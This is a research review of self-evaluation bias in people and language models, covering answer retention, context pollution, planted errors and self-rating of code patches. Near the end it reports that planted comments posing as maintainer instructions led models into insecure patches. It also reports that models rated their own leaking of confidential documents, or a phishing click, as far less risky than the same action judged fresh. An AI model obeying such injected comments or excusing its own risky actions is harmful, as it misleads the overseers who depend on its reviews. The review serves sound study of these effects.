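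Other attempts have also given mixed results. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a 2022 study with a mixed outcome alongside the failed replication by Białek and colleagues. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw in a preregistered study. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, tested the question in an economics laboratory. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. Imagined losses in a questionnaire may be too weak to produce the effect reliably.

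A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, covered more than 160 studies of escalation, the tendency to persist with failing projects. It found strong evidence that people persist more when they have already spent more time or money. This isn't quite evidence about authors, because a manager who takes over someone else's project inherits the spending too.

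### Responsibility or preference

Even where Staw's effect appears, responsibility may not be the cause. People who choose a project usually prefer it to the alternative, while many who inherit it would have chosen the other one. Suppose that after bad news, everyone who prefers a project gives it $12 million and everyone who prefers its rival gives it $8 million. People who chose the project will give it $12 million on average. If half of those who inherited it would have chosen the rival, their average will be $10 million. The groups will differ by $2 million even though responsibility had no effect.

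Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, tested this explanation in two experiments. Participants who had inherited a course of action but preferred it anyway reinvested about as much, and persisted about as long, as those who had chosen it. Once the researchers took preference into account, responsibility made no further difference. The results of three other experiments partly conflict with this, because both responsibility and an earlier preference for the investment made people more likely to reinvest.

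If Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are right, handing a decision to a new person helps only when that person would have decided differently. This resembles the problem of shared errors. An organisation would then gain more from a reviewer with a different view than from one who merely wasn't involved in the decision.

Field evidence doesn't settle whether people judge their own decisions worse than fresh reviewers do. *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals* (Schoorman, 1988) examined ratings of 354 clerical employees in a large public organisation. Supervisors who had taken part in hiring or promoting an employee, and had agreed with the decision, gave higher ratings than supervisors who had played no part. Those who had taken part but disagreed gave lower ratings.

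These judgements affected real employees, which makes them more informative than answers to an imaginary investment problem. The pattern looks like supervisors defending their earlier opinions, but they may also have correctly judged which candidates would do well. Showing bias would require a separate measure of how well each employee worked, or ratings of the same employee by supervisors who had been randomly assigned to take part in the hiring or not.

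The usual remedy is to have one person make the first decision and another decide whether to continue. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested this in a working organisation and found "conditional support". The remedy may depend on how close the second person feels to the first. In the three experiments in *Vicarious entrapment*, second decision-makers put more money into the failing programme when they took the first person's perspective or when their interests depended on the first person's. People may even be swayed by what a stranger has put into something. Białek and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Olivola in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had put time, effort and money into it. A reviewer who first hears from the author how hard the work was may lose some of the benefit of being new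 to it.

### Liking something more after choosing it

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household goods, let them choose one of two, and then asked them to rate the goods again. They tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this as evidence of *choice-supportive bias*, in which people grow more confident in an option because they chose it, without new evidence. An author who picks one of two possible designs for a program could overrate it in the same way.

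Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the experiment would give this result even if choosing had no effect on what people like. Ratings are imprecise, so a person may give two items the same rating but still prefer one of them, and the choice then reveals which.

For example, someone might give two holiday destinations 6 out of 10 each, when the true value of each is equally likely to be 5 or 7. That makes four equally likely cases. When the true values differ, the person chooses the better destination, and when they are the same, the choice doesn't matter.

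| True values | Value of the chosen one | Value of the rejected one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 and 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 and 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 |

If the second ratings are right on average, the chosen destination's rating will rise from 6 to 6.5 and the rejected one's will fall from 6 to 5.5. The gap between the ratings will grow by one point even though the person likes each destination as much as before.

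To test this objection, researchers can have some people rate the items twice before choosing, so that the choice can't influence either rating. Chen and Risen found that the gap widened in this order too. Results from the usual order therefore show an effect of choosing only if the gap is larger than when people choose last.

When authors rate their own work more highly than strangers do, they may be biased, but they may also have good reason. Someone who wrote three drafts and handed in the best has compared it with two drafts that a stranger hasn't seen.

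Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, avoided the objection that choices may simply reveal existing preferences by having people make choices that their preferences couldn't guide. Participants rated holiday destinations and then chose between pairs of them, believing that the names were flashing past too quickly to read. The screen actually showed only meaningless symbols. After each choice, the researchers told participants which destination they had picked. Participants then gave higher ratings than before to the destinations they believed they had chosen. Their ratings did not rise in this way when a computer made the choice for them.

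This is good evidence that choosing something, or at least believing that one has chosen it, can change how much people like it, but it doesn't show why. The participants thought they had perceived the names unconsciously, so they could reasonably have thought, "I must like Greece, since I picked it without even seeing the word." They would then have been using their own choice as evidence of their tastes, as in Fleming and Daw's model, except that the choice was worthless as evidence and they didn't know it. The ratings would have been the same if participants had wanted to feel consistent.

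A person's rating of a holiday in Greece also can't be right or wrong. If choosing a holiday adds half a point to its rating, choosing a design might add half a point to an engineer's rating of it. But the engineer could still find all the faults in the design and mind them less.

### Finding real faults in the same work

Few of these experiments have an author and a stranger look for real faults in the same finished work. The proofreading studies come closest, but the faults in them are misprints. Trouche and colleagues kept the argument and the judge the same and knew which answers were right, but their participants thought they were reading an opponent's argument. Staw's scenario and Sharot's holiday choices had no faults for participants to find.

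A more direct experiment would ask, say, 40 engineers to each design something that others could build and test. Each engineer would review their own design and one other without knowing the test results. Differences in skill would largely cancel out because every engineer would do both kinds of review. Researchers could use the test results to check which reported faults were real, then compare recall and false alarms for the same designs under both kinds of review.

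Even this would not show the cause, because the second engineer would differ from the author in knowledge as well as in memory of the work.

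## Experiments on models that see their own earlier answer

Researchers can delete a model's earlier answer from its context and ask the same model the question again. Kumaran and colleagues did this with short factual questions, and others have since edited the histories of much longer conversations. Most of these researchers measured whether the model kept its answer, how confident it was, or how well it did the next piece of work. They didn't ask it to review its earlier work.

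### Showing or hiding the first answer

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. Each question named a city and gave two possible latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and the model picked one. It answered about 76% of such questions correctly.

A second message then asked for a final answer and offered advice that Kumaran and colleagues had invented but attributed to another model. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or consisted only of "xx". The message also gave the adviser's supposed accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100% in steps of ten. In half of the conditions the model could still see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that with "xx" too. The model answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions (2 × 3 × 6).

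The researchers didn't ask the model how confident it was. They calculated its confidence from the raw scores, x_a and x_b, that it gave to the two possible answers:

confidence in a = e^(x_a/τ) ÷ (e^(x_a/τ) + e^(x_b/τ))

A larger τ pulls the result towards 50%. The researchers set τ to 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions. With this method, the context contains no statement of confidence that could affect the second answer.

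Models changed their first answer in 32.5% of trials when it was hidden from them and in 13.1% when it was visible. Nearly all the changes came after contrary advice. The table shows how often four models switched after such advice.

| Model, after contrary advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
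| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o followed contrary advice almost regardless of whether it could see its earlier answer. But without advice, it switched in 35.2% of trials when its answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible, so, like the other models, it was more likely to keep an answer it could see.

A model that can't see its first answer just answers again, and some answers will differ by chance, so a switch isn't a change of mind in the ordinary sense. For Gemma 3 12B, the averages imply that it switched about one time in eight when its first answer was hidden and it got no advice. When it could see its first answer and got no contrary advice, it never switched.

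Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal observer, who starts from the model's initial confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule. When the model gets no advice, the ideal observer has nothing to update on, so confidence should stay the same. The model's confidence differed from this ideal by an average of 0.001 when its first answer was hidden, but was too high by 0.210 when the answer was visible. An increase of that size would take a model from 70% sure to about 90% sure after it had seen nothing new except its own answer.

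### Copying, visible facts and ownership

One explanation is that the model copies the visible answer without looking at the question again. To test this, the researchers asked the model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model switched away from the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own correct one, so it was reading the question. Some of the advice also pointed to the wrong number, so the trials in which the model kept the wrong answer don't measure how often it failed to notice an error.

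Another possible explanation is that models give more weight to whatever is in the context than to facts they must recall from training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model did not need to recall them. The model still switched less often when it could see its earlier answer (17.2% of trials) than when it could not (33.2%).

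The last control kept the answer visible but told the model that another model of similar size had given it. The switching rate was 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is the study's best evidence that ownership matters. But the new message also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown and invited the model to change the other model's answer. Either phrase could have made the model more likely to switch. A cleaner test would change only who the answer was attributed to.

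Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, looked for a similar effect in how models describe options. In one test, an instance of a model chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. Either that instance or a second one that knew the decision then explained the neutral traits, and GPT-4o scored how favourable each explanation was. Across 19 models, the explanations were usually neutral or favourable for the chosen candidate and unfavourable for the rejected one.

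This has the weakness that Chen and Risen found in experiments on people, because the models may have chosen the candidate whose traits they already rated more highly. That is a less likely explanation for the results of another test, in which models had to say which features belonged to which option. They were more accurate about the good features of options they had chosen, even though the full list was still in their context. Larger models generally showed less of this bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant amount.

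### Too much weight on criticism

The models that tended to keep their answers when they could see them also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, or 4 to 1 odds, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The adviser is 7/3 times as likely to disagree with a wrong answer as with a right one, so the odds fall to 4 ÷ (7/3), or about 1.7 to 1. The model should now be about 63% confident and keep its answer. In general, an ideal observer in this two-choice task keeps its answer whenever its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy.

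When its answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B was more likely to keep it than to switch only if its initial confidence was much higher than that. The right-hand column gives the threshold.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence an ideal observer needs | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The top row is the oddest. The prompt said that 50% was random chance, so the advice was no better than a coin toss, but the model still usually followed it unless it was more than 77% sure.

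On average, contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. At that rate, the model in the example would fall from 80% to about 37% instead of 63%. Supporting advice had nearly the right effect, with a ratio of 1.095. The ratios for contrary advice were 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. The researchers couldn't calculate one for o1-preview because OpenAI doesn't release the scores they needed.

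Training may be responsible, because developers often train models on human ratings, which can reward agreeing with the user. But a tendency to agree should, on its own, make a model overrate support as well as criticism, and these models didn't overrate support. Whatever the cause, a programmer who asks "Are you sure?" could get a retraction that is weak evidence of a fault in the code.

The two faults can partly cancel out. After contrary advice, Gemma 3 12B was underconfident by 0.300 when its answer was hidden and overconfident by 0.086 when it was visible. Gemma 3 27B went from underconfident by 0.338 to overconfident by 0.007. Both models did better on this measure when they could see their answers, but large errors in opposite directions can also average out to nearly zero.

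### Whether keeping an answer is bad judgement

In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumaran and colleagues write that models kept their answers "at rates exceeding optimal decision-making". This compares the models with an ideal observer, and doesn't show that they would have been right more often if they had switched more.

Accuracy is a poor test here because the advice was invented. Advice that always contradicts the model is right only when the model is wrong, which was about a quarter of the time, whatever accuracy the prompt claimed. If Gemma 3 12B had switched equally often from right and wrong answers, it would have ended up with about 33% right when its answer was hidden and 55% when it was visible. It switched more when it was less sure, so the real figures were probably somewhat higher. Sticking to its answers would have improved its accuracy, but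 only because the advice was much less accurate than the prompt claimed.

Without advice, switching one answer in eight should hardly change accuracy, because a second random draw from the same probabilities is on average no better or worse than the first.

A judge is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are right. When Gemma 3 12B saw its own answer and got no advice, it kept every answer, so its accuracy did not change. But its confidence rose by about 0.21 from a level that had roughly matched its accuracy, so its calibration must have got worse.

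Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They placed an answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They repeated this with all four options for each question, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it might never have given. The design resembles tests for self-attribution bias, except that it measures confidence in an answer.

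The researchers grouped the ratings into ten bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across them, a measure called expected calibration error. A perfectly calibrated judge scores 0. Placing the answer in the model's own turn raised the error by 0.098 to 0.261 on average, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the error rose by 0.077 to 0.113. The increase was close to zero for some combinations of model and task, such as Gemma 3 27B on school mathematics (0.004 to 0.020).

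These results show leniency more clearly than poor discrimination. Exactly one of the four options was right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the options were in the model's own turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's. Lowering all the ratings would have made them more accurate, even if the model still couldn't tell which option was right. However, some wrong answers that got almost no confidence in the user's turn got as much as 60% in the model's. If the increase in confidence goes mainly to wrong answers, a stricter cut-off won't fix the problem.

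Seeing its own earlier answer can damage a model's calibration, but neither study showed that it lowers final accuracy. This may not matter to a developer who only needs the answer, but a developer who uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to send to a human will send too few.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In longer tasks, a mistake can also affect the work that comes after it. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues called one form of this *hallucination snowballing*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a number was prime. The models often began with a wrong yes or no and then made false claims to support it, such as listing factors that didn't multiply to the number. When the researchers presented these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Those models are now old, and the experiment compared making claims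 with checking them, rather than checking in the original session with checking in a new one.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they gave the model a word, and it had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models did this almost perfectly on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

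To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of conversation length, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. They scored each new step against the previous total, right or wrong. If the total should be 40 but the history shows 43, and the next word is worth 5, then 48 counts as correct. Carrying a wrong total forward therefore didn't count as a new error. Even so, the more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. With an error-free history, they were still somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of length alone.

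Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict likely text will follow a run of mistakes with another mistake. Larger models were still affected, but models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were not. This is encouraging, since most current models can reason this way, but the task was adding a number to a total, which is easier to do afresh than reconsidering the design of a program. The experiment also didn't test whether somebody else's wrong totals would do as much harm.

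Mistakes about what the user wants may be harder for a model to correct. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared models that received a complete task in one message with models that received it bit by bit from a simulated user. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the task arrived bit by bit. The models tended to guess at missing details, attempt a full answer too early, and then fail to recover. But the model's own earlier attempts are only one of the differences between the two setups, so this figure alone doesn't show how much damage those attempts did.

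### Context pollution in real conversations

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this by deleting the model's earlier replies from conversations that revealed mathematics problems gradually. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the problems, the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns, which made the final answer wrong.

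The researchers then asked four models to write the next reply in real conversations between people and chatbots, giving them different amounts of the conversation history. GPT-5 compared each reply with the one the same model wrote with the full history.

| History supplied | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
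| Only the latest exchange | Often about as good |
| User's messages only | Slightly lower quality, equally relevant |
| Nothing but the current message | Much worse |

This is partly because people often change the subject. About 36% of the later messages made sense on their own, so the earlier conversation was little help in answering them. In the main comparison, the earlier replies also came from the recorded conversations, so the models were mostly continuing another model's work. When the researchers gave each model its own earlier replies instead, it often did about as well with only the user's messages as with the whole conversation.

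Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for errors and habits that spread from a model's earlier replies into later ones. In one case, a user asked for code to group data with UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting that suited only UMAP, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed.

To see how common this was, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine GPT-5.2's replies in 150 conversations. It flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3%), in 59 of the conversations. GPT-5.2 had followed its earlier approach instead of the user's new instruction in 39 turns, reused unsuitable code in 30, and repeated a false statement in 27. The researchers checked some of the flagged turns themselves, but the total depends on one model's judgement.

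The researchers retested the three main kinds of flagged problem after replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and none of the problems came back. This rules out length as the main cause, but little else. A model can't carry over code from an earlier reply once that code has been replaced, whoever wrote it. Keeping the original text but moving it into a document supplied by the user would have been a better test of whether authorship matters. Retesting only the flagged turns also exaggerates the improvement, because some of the flags were probably mistakes or chance results that would not have recurred anyway.

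Sometimes a model needs its earlier replies. One user asked for citations, received a list, and then wrote that the second one wasn't working. A model can't identify that citation without seeing the list. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide when to keep the replies. This preserved over 99% of the full history's performance with only 87% of the text, which suggests that the replies were worth keeping fairly often.

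### Separating the request from the work

A follow-up from November 2026, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, tried to remove the pollution without losing the useful parts. Before each reply, a separate model call, the analyzer, uses only the user's messages to write a specification of what the user wants. It then reads the assistant's work and compares it with the specification. In the version called Reset, the software discards the old conversation and gives the assistant the specification and a note of what it had got right.

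The order of these steps mattered. In the first two rows of the table, the analyzer adds its findings to the conversation without deleting anything. The rows differ only in whether the analyzer could see the assistant's messages while working out the request.

| Analyzer's view while working out the request | Mathematics | Code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
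| Whole conversation | 40% | 11% | 8% |
| No analyzer | 60% | 16% | 4% |

For mathematics and code, using an analyzer that had seen the assistant's attempts gave worse results than using no analyzer. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said didn't close the gap. The analyzer and the assistant were both GPT-5-mini, but the analyzer ran in a separate call, with its own prompt and the task of checking someone else's conversation. That separation was evidently not enough to keep it from being influenced by a bad interpretation it read before forming its own.

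Each of these results comes from a single run on a small set of problems (about 20 to 25 per task, judging by the percentages). The researchers had picked these problems because the model usually failed them, but the broader method also worked on problems they had not picked for that reason. On 107 database problems, a related model got 56.1% right with the full history, 69.2% without its own replies and 75.7% with Reset. On 100 coding problems, Reset raised the score from 83% to 92%.

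Summaries did not help here, although they had done well in Huang and colleagues' conversations. Faithfully condensing the history of the database problems gave scores between 47.7% and 53.3%, no better than leaving the history alone. None of the 340 summaries identified an error by the assistant. Shortening a conversation can remove clutter, but a faithful summary keeps any misunderstanding it contained.

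Most of what the assistant had written was harmless. The researchers took 111 passages from 30 conversations and reran the last turn with and without each one. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 0.02 on average. Sixteen passages changed accuracy by at least 0.25, up or down, compared with about nine expected by chance. Reset indiscriminately removed nearly everything, including all the passages that had been helping.

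Removing a model's own earlier messages is a serious problem for agents that use tools. In a simulated telephone helpdesk, three models solved between 68% and 79% of cases with their full history and none without their own messages. Those messages contained the results of their diagnostic tests, so without them the models kept running the same tests until they ran out of steps. None of the versions with an analyzer beat the full history.

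Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, propose looking for the particular misunderstanding instead. Suppose a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records this as "before 6 p.m.". Every flight it suggests will be wrong, and the user will reject the first one without necessarily explaining why. Their method considers each flight *x* that the user might really want, gives it a probability *b(x)* in light of the whole conversation, and scores each recorded requirement *i* by how much of that probability it rules out:

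c_i = Σ b(x) × [1 − ℓ_i(x)]

Here ℓ_i(x) is 1 if requirement *i* allows flight *x* and 0 otherwise. If the "before 6 p.m." requirement excludes exactly the evening flights, and those have a combined probability of 70%, its score is 0.70. The software deletes requirements with very high scores, asks the user about doubtful ones, and keeps the rest.

Morosini and colleagues have a separate controller handle the repair after the assistant gives a wrong answer, because a misunderstanding in the assistant's record could also distort its attempts to find out what went wrong. This method reached the right answer in 46% to 79% fewer extra turns than the best alternative, depending on the subject. However, the controller starts work only after a user has said that the answer is wrong, which is an advantage many reviewers lack.

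## Experiments that put the same error or action in the model's own turn

Deleting a model's earlier reply removes both the text and the sign that the model wrote it. Two studies, one by Tsui and one by Khullar and colleagues, kept the text and changed where it appeared in the conversation. Tsui planted errors and counted how often models corrected them. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate patches and other actions, many of which the models had just produced.

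### Planted errors

Tsui gave each model a question and a wrong answer. In the external condition, the user's message contained both, and the model replied in a new turn. In the internal condition, the user's message contained only the question. The model's turn began with the wrong answer, as if the model had written it, and the model continued from there. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted text was "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn without correcting it. When the same words came from the user, the model objected and answered 2.

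Tsui used three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had inserted into the solution, and 448 harder mathematics problems with genuine mistakes by language models. The main test covered 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering. A response counted as correct if it reached the right final answer. The blind spot is then

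1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A score of 0 means that the model does equally well in both conditions, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own turn. For example, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Tsui had fine-tuned solved 36.3% of the school problems when the error was in its own turn and 55.6% when it was in the user's message:

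1 − (0.363 ÷ 0.556) = 0.347

The average for the 14 models was much higher, at 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy and what happened when Tsui added "Wait" after an error in the model's turn.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
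| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Four of the models had a similar blind spot (62.8%) on logic puzzles and on keeping track of shuffled objects. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a smaller one (41.4%). It corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message, so it plainly knew the answers. But it corrected only 42.7% of those in its own turn, compared with 65.5% on school mathematics. Perhaps a model is less likely to keep writing after a short, complete answer, whereas a worked solution leaves more chances to go back.

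This suggests that the test is limited as evidence about reviewing, because nobody asks for a review. A user who sends a question with an answer attached seems to want a comment on the answer, whereas a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has to interrupt itself unprompted. The blind spot therefore combines a failure to notice errors with a failure to mention them, and a programmer who asks "Is this patch correct?" has already addressed the second by requesting a review.

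### Asking the model to check

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning, then told the model to audit that reasoning and explicitly correct any wrong result. In some conditions they also repeated the claim verbatim in a user's message, a tool's output, or a block marked as memory. They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each.

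When Qwen2.5-72B was only asked to audit, it named and rejected the wrong claim in 16.7% of the mathematics problems. When the claim also appeared as a memory, it did so in 70.0%. In ten of the 12 combinations, at least one new position made a significant difference, and the best position raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the model already caught most errors.

Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate at which the model rejected it by only 6.7 points. Repeating it in meaningless tags raised the rate by 23.3 points, and presenting it as a memory raised it by 53.3. The memory role therefore seems to account for about 30 of the 53.3 points, beyond any attention that repetition might draw to the claim. A general warning that the model's previous thoughts might contain errors did worse, with the model rejecting the claim in just 3.3% of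 cases.

Asking a model to check is therefore not enough to remove the blind spot. However, the final answers hardly changed, and the models often worked out the right result again without mentioning the wrong one. That is fine for a user who only wants the answer, but a reviewer has to report the error. Chen, Su and colleagues kept only problems on which the model had failed to correct itself before the request, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

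### Why training could cause it

Tsui blames the examples that developers use to train models after the initial stage of predicting text. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "however", in several public training sets. The median example contained none in the ordinary sets, compared with 30 and 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models. People who write answers for training usually hand in a clean version, so their examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction.

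If this is right, models can correct themselves but seldom start to. Consistent with this, adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. On the trivial questions, models with "Wait" in their own turn did better than models correcting a user. But "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, and every answer in these tests was wrong, so the tests couldn't measure how often it would make a model abandon a right answer.

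Tsui also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. This cut its blind spot by 76.0% across the three sets. Over 98% of the traces weren't about mathematics, so the model probably hadn't just become better at mathematics.

The formula slightly overstates the improvement. On school mathematics, the blind spot fell from 0.971 to 0.347, partly because the fine-tuned model became worse at correcting users (55.6%, down from 65.2%). If that rate had stayed the same, the blind spot would have been 0.443. Still, accuracy with the error in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Reasoning traces differ from ordinary training examples in length and style as well as in how often they contain corrections, so the corrections may not explain all of the improvement.

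### Changing the role inside the model

Tsui then looked for the effect of the role in the model's internal state. For each problem *i*, write h_i for the list of numbers that represents the model's state at the last token of the error. The average difference between the two conditions over N problems is

d = (1/N) × Σ (h_i,internal − h_i,external)

Tsui calls *d* the conversational-role direction. Steering, which here means subtracting a multiple of *d* while the model processes an error in its own turn, should make the model's state more like what it would be if the error had come from the user.

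On school mathematics, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%. Steering by the same amount in a random direction left it at 1.9%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. The direction Tsui calculated from school mathematics also worked on the other problems, raising Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions from 13.6% to 48.6%. The other model in this test, Qwen2.5-7B, also improved on both mathematics sets, but its blind spot on the trivial questions was too small for steering to make a clear difference.

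This is good evidence that the role itself affects whether a model corrects an error, because the text stayed the same. The effect doesn't explain the whole gap, since steering at this strength recovered only about 38% of the difference between Llama's two conditions on school mathematics. Stronger steering recovered somewhat more there but made the model worse on the trivial questions. Stronger steering also sometimes made Llama write the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as though it were replying to somebody.

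"Wait" hardly moved the model's state along this direction, even though it worked better than steering. So there seem to be at least two ways to get a correction. One is to make the error look like someone else's, and another is to start a sentence that normally leads to a correction.

### The models' own mistakes

Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, far below the rates for planted errors. With the errors in the user's message, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of the planted school mathematics errors, but only 4.3% of its own mathematical errors from one collection and 9.9% from another.

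The problems varied in difficulty. Without the olympiad-level questions, correction rates in one collection rose from 6–10% to 10–13%. Even then, the models left nearly nine in ten of their own mistakes uncorrected when a user appeared to have made them, and many of these uncorrected mistakes are probably shared errors.

Tsui can't calculate a blind spot here because the test includes only mistakes that the model failed to correct in its own turn. Accuracy in that condition is therefore zero by definition, and the formula would always give 1. Tsui instead calls the 4.3% to 10.8% a lower bound on the share of a model's own errors that it has the knowledge to catch but doesn't. This is a lower bound because a model that doesn't correct an error in the user's message may still have the knowledge and fail to use it for some other reason.

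Even the lower bound is a little uncertain, because a model that answers again in a new setting will sometimes be right by luck, and because the samples were small. The uncertainty range for one of them (5.3%, plus or minus 5.1 points) nearly reaches zero. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might know enough to fix far more of its own mistakes.

For someone deciding how to have work checked, the lower figures matter more. The 64.5% figure is for errors that a model can usually fix, chosen so that lack of knowledge wouldn't affect the result. The natural errors are a better guide, and they suggest that a small model would gain only a little if its work simply appeared in the user's message.

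### Ratings of patches and actions

Khullar and colleagues came closer to an actual review by asking ten models to rate patches in three formats. In the same-turn format, the model writes a patch and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch is in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the baseline format, the patch is in the user's message in a new context.

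The test of correctness used real software bugs from SWE-bench, a collection with test suites that show whether a patch works. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that there would be enough faulty patches. The models rated each patch without running it.

| How the model saw its own patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New context, in the user's message | 0.99 | 1 |
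| In the model's previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| In the same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 11 |

These appear to be GPT-5's ratings of its own patches, according to the results caption, but the main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Either way, an AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a judge that can't run the code, so it would be unwise to expect reviews from a new context to be this accurate elsewhere.

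Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so the model became both more lenient and worse at telling good patches from bad. A stricter cut-off can't fully correct that.

In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like instructions from the project's maintainers but led to security holes. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comments. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own. The test included no safe patches, so this is evidence only of leniency.

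In a simulated company where Claude Opus 4 could forward confidential documents to outsiders, it sometimes rated such a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. These reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. An earlier paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a smaller average shift in a similar situation, where models that had to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

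All of these interactions were short. In a real session, a coding agent may try several approaches and defend one of them to the user before anyone asks for a review. Khullar and colleagues didn't test such sessions, where the bias could be larger or smaller.

### Why fixed examples can miss the bias

Developers usually test a reviewer on stored examples, because they can check the right answers once and reuse them. When the researchers placed another model's patches in the judge's own turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who ran this test would conclude that asking a follow-up question works as well as opening a new conversation.

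Suppose the developer then finds that only 5 of 100 stored faulty patches score 7 or higher, and sets the model to accept any patch with that rating. In use, the model rates patches it has just written and gives the faulty ones two extra points, so those that would have scored 5 or 6 also pass. Working patches still score about what they did in the test, so the developer may not notice the problem until the code fails.

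The comparison between 0.99 and 0.89 is confounded, though. If the caption is right, the 0.89 comes from GPT-5 judging its own patches and the 0.99 from Claude Sonnet 4 judging GPT-5's, so the judge changes along with the origin of the patch. A larger comparison, in which each model rated its own patches and those of the other models, provides better evidence. Ratings increased mostly when the judge and author were the same model.

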